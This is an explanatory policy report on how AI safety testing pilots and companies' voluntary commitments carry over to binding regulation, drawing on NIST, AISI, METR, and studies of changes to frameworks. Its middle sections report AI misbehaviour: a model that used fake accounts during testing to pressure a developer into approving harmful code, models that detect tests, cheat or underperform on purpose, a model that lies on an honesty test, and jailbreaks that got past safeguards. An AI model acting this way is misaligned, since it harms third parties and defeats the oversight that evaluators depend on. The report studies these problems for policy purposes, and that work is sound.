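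NIST counted it as a violation if a chatbot withheld information it was allowed to give. This would be worth copying in a law, because it prevents a developer from getting a perfect score by making its chatbot refuse everything. NIST decided which questions would count towards the score after the testing, which is reasonable in an exploratory pilot but in a binding regime would let an evaluator choose the questions that produce the result it wants. NIST plans to work on measuring the uncertainty in its scores, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

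The pilot set no pass/fail threshold for applications. A chatbot's ability to keep a plot twist secret is also weak evidence of whether a model would withhold instructions for a weapon, since developers put far more effort into preventing models from giving out such instructions.

### Singapore pairs companies with testers

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested products that companies were already using or preparing to use. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing, paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations came from ten industries, including healthcare and finance.

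The participants found that they first had to work out which risks mattered for each product, and that nobody had suitable test data ready. They also learned to check a system's intermediate steps, because a test of the final answer alone can miss errors. For example, a chatbot that looks up company policies might give the right answer from an outdated document. Many participants used language models to grade the results, which is inexpensive, but the pilot's organisers advised checking those grades against human judgement.

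This is useful evidence about the work testing involves, and it suggests that a law requiring companies to "run the standard tests" would often require tests that don't exist. It provides little evidence about repeatability, because each pair designed tests for its own product and nobody could see whether another tester would have reached the same verdict. The testing firms also had a commercial reason to keep their partners happy. A follow-up could give one hospital's chatbot to three firms and compare their reports.

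### Joint tests by government institutes

In November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean government institutes that test advanced AI all evaluated the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it was given. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the score.

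A larger exercise, led by Singapore, looked at language more closely. Institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, so a model that passes in English may fail in another language. Both people and a language model judged the answers, and the language model was more reliable in some languages than in others. Literal translation was also a problem, because it can remove the local context that made a prompt harmful.

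In 2025, the institutes moved on to testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They focused on testing methods rather than on ranking models. Two accurate tests of the same agent can give very different results if their settings differ. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while a tester who allows ten will see at least one success 89% of the time. An attacker can usually try more than once, so a rule that doesn't specify the number of attempts leaves out an important part of the danger.

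Results also vary with how the data are analyzed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is roughly how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised these horizons by 28% to 47%. A plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a model measured at 20 hours could have a true horizon of about 9 or 46 hours, so a legal threshold of 40 hours would be hard to apply.

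The estimated speed of progress was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A rule that requires a new safety review whenever the measured horizon doubles would therefore be more dependable than one with a fixed limit, but it would need another way to set the horizon for the first review.

### Government tests before release

The UK and US institutes have tested models before release with the companies' consent, which is the closest thing to a trial of compulsory testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes later jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

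The US and UK AI safety institutes tested Claude's and o1's skills in biology, hacking and software development. The US institute also tried publicly known methods of getting around Claude's safeguards, and most of them worked. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. The difference is four challenges, which is a weak basis for a legal decision.

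The government institutes warned that they had tested the models with limited time and resources. They published detailed results about four weeks after Anthropic released its model and two weeks after OpenAI released o1, too late for outsiders to use the findings to argue for a delay. The results compared each model with others, but nobody had agreed on a score that would stop a release. These voluntary tests therefore showed that governments can test unreleased models and publish what they find, but not what would happen if a government institute told a company to wait.

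Company promises still played a large part in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can presumably keep that pledge by choosing a private evaluator, so the pledge does not replace a government's right to test.

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has shown both the value and the danger of deep access. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took unauthorised actions online. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these included using fake accounts to pressure a real developer into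 approving harmful code.

The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August. Testing only the public version, with its safeguards on, might have missed this behaviour, but the test exposed someone who had not agreed to take part. A law that made such tests routine would also need rules on containing them. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Even with good access, they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

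### METR reviews Anthropic's case for safety

An outside evaluator can also check a developer's argument instead of running its own tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models it covers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it would probably have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model. It adds that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any remaining problems. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

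In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. After receiving Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes and kept its conclusions.

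METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the conclusion is much less durable, because each more capable successor needs a new argument that it is safe.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. An insensitive method provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that an assessment would flag 30% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If it doesn't flag the model, the chance of danger falls only to about 16%. If the assessment would flag 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, the same result would lower the chance to about 1%.

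METR had access to the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the safeguards.

As a trial of outside review, this was a partial success. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic allowed it to. But METR also agreed with the main conclusion, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have used its veto if METR had called the risk high. No finding in the review would have automatically delayed a model or forced Anthropic to add a safeguard.

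A review by METR (2026) shows that outside reviewers can catch both weak arguments and small mistakes. In May, METR assessed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

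Access depended on what Anthropic offered each time. In an earlier review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) saw an unredacted report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But it can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

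That remaining power mattered in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing.

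In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a binding rule, crossing that threshold might trigger new duties, and outsiders can't check METR's judgment without the evidence.

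### Gaming the tests

A developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can choose settings that make its model look weak, such as a single attempt, a short time limit and no software tools. It will probably choose more generous settings when it advertises how well the model writes code. Regulators could require safety tests to allow at least as many attempts, as much time and as many tools as the developer allows in the tests it advertises.

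Companies can also train a model to score well on a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to game the benchmarks that companies report. Secret tests are harder to train for, but other laboratories can't repeat them and companies can't easily challenge a mistake. A compromise would be to keep a large pool of secret tasks, let several approved laboratories draw from it, and publish the tasks after they are retired.

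AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected before release (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to examine the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely, and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also filled in a checklist designed to show whether the results might be misleading, and its answers made METR more confident in the results. But the checklist is reliable only if OpenAI knew the correct answers and gave them honestly.

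### What a legal duty would add

A law could make such answers more reliable by penalising companies that give false ones. It could also set a minimum testing period and give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw, which the EU's AI Office can already demand for general-purpose models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a voluntary, month-long assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company could leave at any point and redact non-public information, and a company with something serious to hide could have declined to join.

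Legal access would partly solve the problem of redactions too. An official bound by secrecy could read what METR wasn't allowed to publish, check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion, and tell the public the result. People would still have to trust the official, but they wouldn't have to rely on an evaluator whose access depends on the company.

METR's dependence on Anthropic is the main complaint in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses such ties. Its published criticism makes it hard to dismiss the reviews as a rubber stamp, but METR can't order a company to change its behaviour, as a bank supervisor can order a bank. It can only try persuasion or public embarrassment.

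A law requiring companies to test their AI systems wouldn't improve the tests, and a bad test would still produce bad results. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. The difficulty may be growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

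A law could also require the test at the wrong moment. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than testing one model at its release. Developers use new models internally before selling them, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent any harm a model does inside the company before then. But regular assessments would be harder to standardise because they have to cover monitoring, security and staff practices as well as a model's scores.

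Before making outside evaluation compulsory, a government could ask two teams to assess the same company with the same access, and keep the teams apart until each had decided whether the company's models had crossed a threshold. If both teams had full access and still disagreed, the government would know that a stronger right of access wouldn't be enough and that the threshold needed revising.

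## Voluntary commitments as experiments

AI companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before any law required it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary.

### What a promise can test

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that companies' promises can serve as prototypes for regulation. An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get this advice and that terrorists couldn't steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to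 run a copy of it.

Companies can try different ways of testing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. In the ideal test, novices would try to make one with and without the model's help, but that would be far too dangerous. Researchers could instead give them harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or ask the model questions about biology. The questions cost little and can identify models that are unlikely to be useful advisers, but a model can answer them correctly without being dangerous. Companies that try these methods can learn how much each one costs and what it misses before a legislature has to choose between them.

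Karnofsky adds that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who don't expect them at all can agree on such a promise, because it requires little beyond testing until the capability appears. For the same reason, a company could keep the promise for years by running tests, and lawmakers wouldn't learn whether the company would delay a valuable product.

Promises also lack most of what makes an experiment informative. Companies choose whether to sign, so there is no proper comparison group. They often write the promise themselves and can change it later, so there is no fixed measure of success. Many promises don't require them to report what they did. The record is therefore observational, though it can still be useful. If one company appoints a senior officer to oversee its safety policy, others can't easily argue that this is impossible. But nobody can tell from the record whether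 the promise caused the appointment.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers try to make their models misbehave, protect unreleased model weights, help people identify AI-generated images and audio, and report their models' limitations. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The White House didn't set up any way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

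Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4. The average was 54%, or 53.3% in the more detailed results.

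Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The detailed results also give an average of 22.9%, but 17% matches the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google must have met just one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.

These scores measure public disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights well and still score zero. It might have a good reason for secrecy, since describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

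High scores can be misleading too. The average score for identifying AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that didn't make image or audio models got the points automatically. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies that want customers would do that anyway. The commitment on protecting children didn't define what that required, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got a point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

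The scoring also provides a rough measure of ambiguity. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). If each researcher awarded about as many points as the final scores contain, Cohen's kappa is about 0.5, below what researchers often call substantial agreement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, but companies' documents also varied in detail, so clearer commitments wouldn't have removed all of it.

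The first seven companies averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. This gap may not be an effect of the commitments, since Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted them better. They recommend that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to clarify what they did differently because of their promises. Researchers can't rely on a company to answer that question about itself, so they should also apply the 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023 and to companies that never signed. If the signatories improved no more than the others, the promises probably had little effect on disclosure.

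### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments included a general promise to report. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes this promise, which is to be publicly transparent except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The companies also agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". They were therefore committed to reporting but could largely decide how much to report.

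Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks that December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a crude comparison between companies that signed and companies that didn't. Five of the seven signatories it covers had published a framework by June 2026, while Mistral and Z.ai had not. Neither of the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had published one. But three of the five signatories with frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had them when the summit took place. Without those three, two of four signatories published a framework, compared with none of the two non-signatories, and that difference is far too small to show that signing had an effect.

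*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% to 100%, with lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

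The researchers scored whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good or whether the company followed it. A company could get high marks for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers also call their standard aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it broke two-thirds of its promises. They came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which finished third with 24%. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check them.

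A framework that combined the best answer to each criterion would score 54%. This shows lawmakers how much at least one company has already been willing to promise on each criterion. The best answers on governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. The best answers on risk analysis would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt governance practices that already exist elsewhere, whereas the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. A law could therefore require a board-level risk committee fairly soon, but a numerical limit on acceptable risk might require a calculation that nobody knows how to do.

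However, promising to do something is weaker evidence that it is feasible than doing it. Companies outside the five leading developers gave the best answer on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have found better solutions, or they may promise more because they feel less pressure to act on what they publish. No company volunteered for some useful practices. For example, all 12 scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference, which METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on.

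The AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators, including safety tests, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded nine companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

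These grades are hard to use as a fixed measure of whether companies keep their promises. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Summer 2026 edition added two new ones. The institute also relies on what companies disclose, and acknowledges that it can't independently verify claims such as Anthropic's statement that most of its framework was in operation. The ranking can also change with the choice of evidence. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit promises, while the index put Google DeepMind well ahead.

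According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous. Someone who scores only the current frameworks would miss this, because a company that drops a promise it can't keep appears to be keeping all its promises.

### Silent revisions

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks to see what changed and whether the companies told their readers. In this study, a commitment is any statement that the company will, intends to or may follow a practice. A change is "material" if it alters the scope of the commitment, its trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force doesn't count.

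Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu counted commitments that became stricter in one way and looser in another as weaker, but leaving out these mixed cases only lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% figure also excludes 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. Neither figure alone is enough to judge whether a framework improved, because a new promise to publish a report may not make up for losing a promise to stop development.

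Zhu's main measure, the "silent revision rate", is the share of material changes that readers couldn't identify from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Suppose a company changes ten commitments. Its changelog describes four changes clearly, mentions the subject of three others without saying whether the rules became stricter or looser, and omits the last three. The strict rate counts both the three unclear changes and the three omissions as silent, which gives 60%, while the lenient rate counts only the omissions, which gives 30%.

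The real figures were similar. Of 392 material changes in revisions that came with some explanation, 64% were silent under the strict measure and 30% under the lenient one. In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that disappeared or moved to another document.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
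| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

The 64% excludes both the worst-explained and the best-explained revisions. xAI published no account of its four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. Anthropic published marked-up copies of five revisions that showed every edit. Zhu examined one of these and found five material changes. If the other four were similar, including all five revisions would lower the original 64% to about 60%.

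Companies were also less open about changes that might look bad. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had mentioned doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace. The company replaced this with a reference to "historical rates" only, but described its thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its main promises in version 3.0, but didn't mention that it had moved its security audit commitments to a separate legal compliance document.

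Zhu doesn't conclude that companies meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook changes to individual sentences. Weakening a commitment can also be sensible if a trial showed that the original test was useless or far too expensive. But outsiders can learn from the trial only if the company identifies the change and explains the reason.

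Language models did most of the coding, which makes the exact figures less certain. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass, even though the study included Anthropic's own framework. Zhu, who had written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test, then reviewed the doubtful cases. No other person independently coded the commitments.

Two other Claude models checked a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was only about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced. That distinction affects only the strict rate, so the lenient rate of 30% is more dependable than the strict rate of 64%. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them also looks fairly solid, since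 the two models put the share at 77% and 78%, compared with Zhu's 85% for the same sample. But models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so people should repeat the check.

Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it makes the commitment stricter or looser. California's law already requires a justification for material changes, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying everything it changed. The strict rate was 60% before that law took effect and 67% afterwards, but there were only three revisions before and five after. Making a complete list would take a company very little work, because it already has both versions.

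### Three disputed promises

Individual disputes can show how a company interprets a promise when keeping it would be inconvenient. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes such disputes at OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The group looks for failures, so its cases don't show how often companies keep their promises.

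The first dispute is about ambiguous wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its framework. According to Gallagher, this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

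OpenAI's framework, in a passage that METR reproduces, requires models at this level to have "robust and effective safeguards" against "the associated risk" before release. The passage alone doesn't settle whether the risk associated with hacking skills includes a model acting on its own. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the framework wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI had a product to defend, and the critics already knew what the company had done, so a fairer test would give several lawyers the whole framework and a description of an unnamed model, then ask each of them which safeguards the model needs.

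Even if OpenAI's interpretation was correct, the requirement was seriously flawed because it depended on an ability that OpenAI couldn't reliably measure. The lack of a good test therefore worked in the company's favour. A binding rule could avoid this by requiring the safeguards unless the company shows that its model lacks the ability.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because this was a coding model.

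A company could have good reasons to exempt some models from a general honesty test. But a coding model that lies about whether its program works can do real damage, and Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater for models that act on a user's behalf. An exemption is also much more convincing if the company writes it down before it has a model to exempt. xAI's framework gave it some discretion, since it described thresholds that the company "may utilize", as quoted by METR.

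xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. That result doesn't prove gaming, because some honest results will fall just below any threshold. But the margin was very small. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that really lied 51% of the time would score 49% or lower about one time in ten, and a company that could repeat the test would have more chances to pass. A law with such a threshold would need to specify which models it covers, how many times a company may run the test and how far below the limit the result must be.

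Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, including hacking, and that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the hacking limits. The final framework in August no longer included them. The draft wasn't a final promise, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change. But anyone who compared Grok 4 with only the final framework wouldn't have known that it had exceeded the draft limits.

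In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the development and deployment of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised it four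 more times by 8 July.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless saw the change as a broken commitment. Karnofsky's point matters for judging Anthropic's honesty, but it also means that we could learn little about a binding rule from the original promise, because a company can sincerely promise to pause while knowing that it can change the promise before pausing becomes too expensive.

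The experience did provide evidence that a safety policy can create pressure to game it. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if a company known for its concern about safety felt this pressure, others probably would too.

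Anthropic's retreat doesn't show that a compulsory pause would fail. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a company $3 billion if its competitors carried on and $500 million if they all had to pause too. A voluntary promise tests whether the company will accept the $3 billion cost, but under a law that covered every competitor, the pause would cost it $500 million. Competitors outside the law's reach would raise that cost.

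If a voluntary promise to stop at a capability threshold became law, companies would still be under pressure to understate their models' capabilities. Fines could increase that pressure, because admitting that a model had crossed the threshold would create a legal duty to stop. The legislature would therefore need to let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed it.

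## What changed when trial rules became binding

Until the end of 2025, Anthropic's safety policy was a promise that the company could rewrite at any time. California's SB 53 then required the largest developers to publish such a policy and follow it, and Anthropic wrote a second document in response. Cases like this, where a promise or a pilot later became a duty, are the most direct evidence of whether trial results hold once a rule is binding. There are few such cases, and usually something besides the law changed at the same time.

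### Anthropic writes a second framework

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and then convened experts to propose a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025, *SB 53*). Besides safety frameworks, SB 53 required reports on new models, protection for whistleblowers and notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

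Anthropic endorsed the law, describing its duties as "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". By that account, the law would change little at responsible labs at first. It would help mainly by stopping them from quietly abandoning their commitments later, when their models were more capable or competition was fiercer.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with California's AI safety law. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. It sorts models' capabilities into tiers and describes how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects model weights and handles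 incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate statement of what it thinks companies should do, including what the law doesn't require.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| First published | September 2023 | December 2025 |
| Legal status | Voluntary | Anthropic's framework for SB 53 and other regulations |
| Purpose | To describe best practice | To meet legal requirements |
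| Account of changes | Marked-up copies since version 2.2 | List of changes |
| Can readers check the changes? | Yes, since version 2.2 | No, because Anthropic withdrew the earlier texts |

The last row is surprising because one would expect the legal document to be easier to check. Zhu found that the compliance framework's list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that the first three texts are no longer available. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a modified framework within 30 days and justify the changes. Anthropic's framework repeats this duty almost word for word, but without the earlier texts, readers have to trust the company's list.

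Gallagher argues that the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. On this reading, Anthropic responded to the law by promising as little as possible, and other companies will do the same. An independent auditor wouldn't help much, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a document it had designed to be easy to comply with.

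The usual defence is that a legal document should contain only what a company can always do. A company that makes 40 specific promises, each with a 98% chance of being kept in a given year, has a 55% chance of breaking at least one if the risks are independent. It can explain and fix a failure under a voluntary policy, but the same failure under a legal document is a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore delete any promise the company might occasionally break, including some that do a lot of good.

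This probably explains part of the difference between the documents, but fear of the fine can't explain much of it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher reported in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. Lawsuits and headlines about breaking the law are likely to worry the company more. Anthropic also wanted one document to satisfy several regulators, which favours general wording.

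Whatever the reason, keeping two documents limited what the law could protect. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development from the voluntary policy. The law didn't prevent this, though Anthropic announced the change openly rather than making the quiet retreat it had warned about. In Anthropic's case, publication became a legal requirement, while much of the detail apparently stayed in the voluntary policy.

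Evidence from one company isn't enough to show that SB 53 caused this. Anthropic might have rewritten its voluntary policy anyway, since it also cited competition and the lack of effective regulation as reasons. A better test would apply the same scoring criteria to every covered developer's documents from before and after January 2026. If other developers put their existing commitments directly into their legal frameworks, the thin document would look like Anthropic's choice rather than a predictable result of the law.

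People also disagree about whether a law should specify more. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want companies to write them either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. A similar body for AI could set minimum safeguards for each level of risk, so companies could no longer comply with a thinner document.

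### How consumer law can enforce a promise

A voluntary promise can create legal risk even without a law like SB 53. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported that the agency was relying on its existing power to police unfair or deceptive practices. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

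A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Suppose a company tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger before release, then releases one without the test. The FTC could argue that the statement misled people who chose the product because of it. It wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the model did any damage. The rule on unfair practices can apply even when a company has promised nothing. But the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits must not outweigh that injury.

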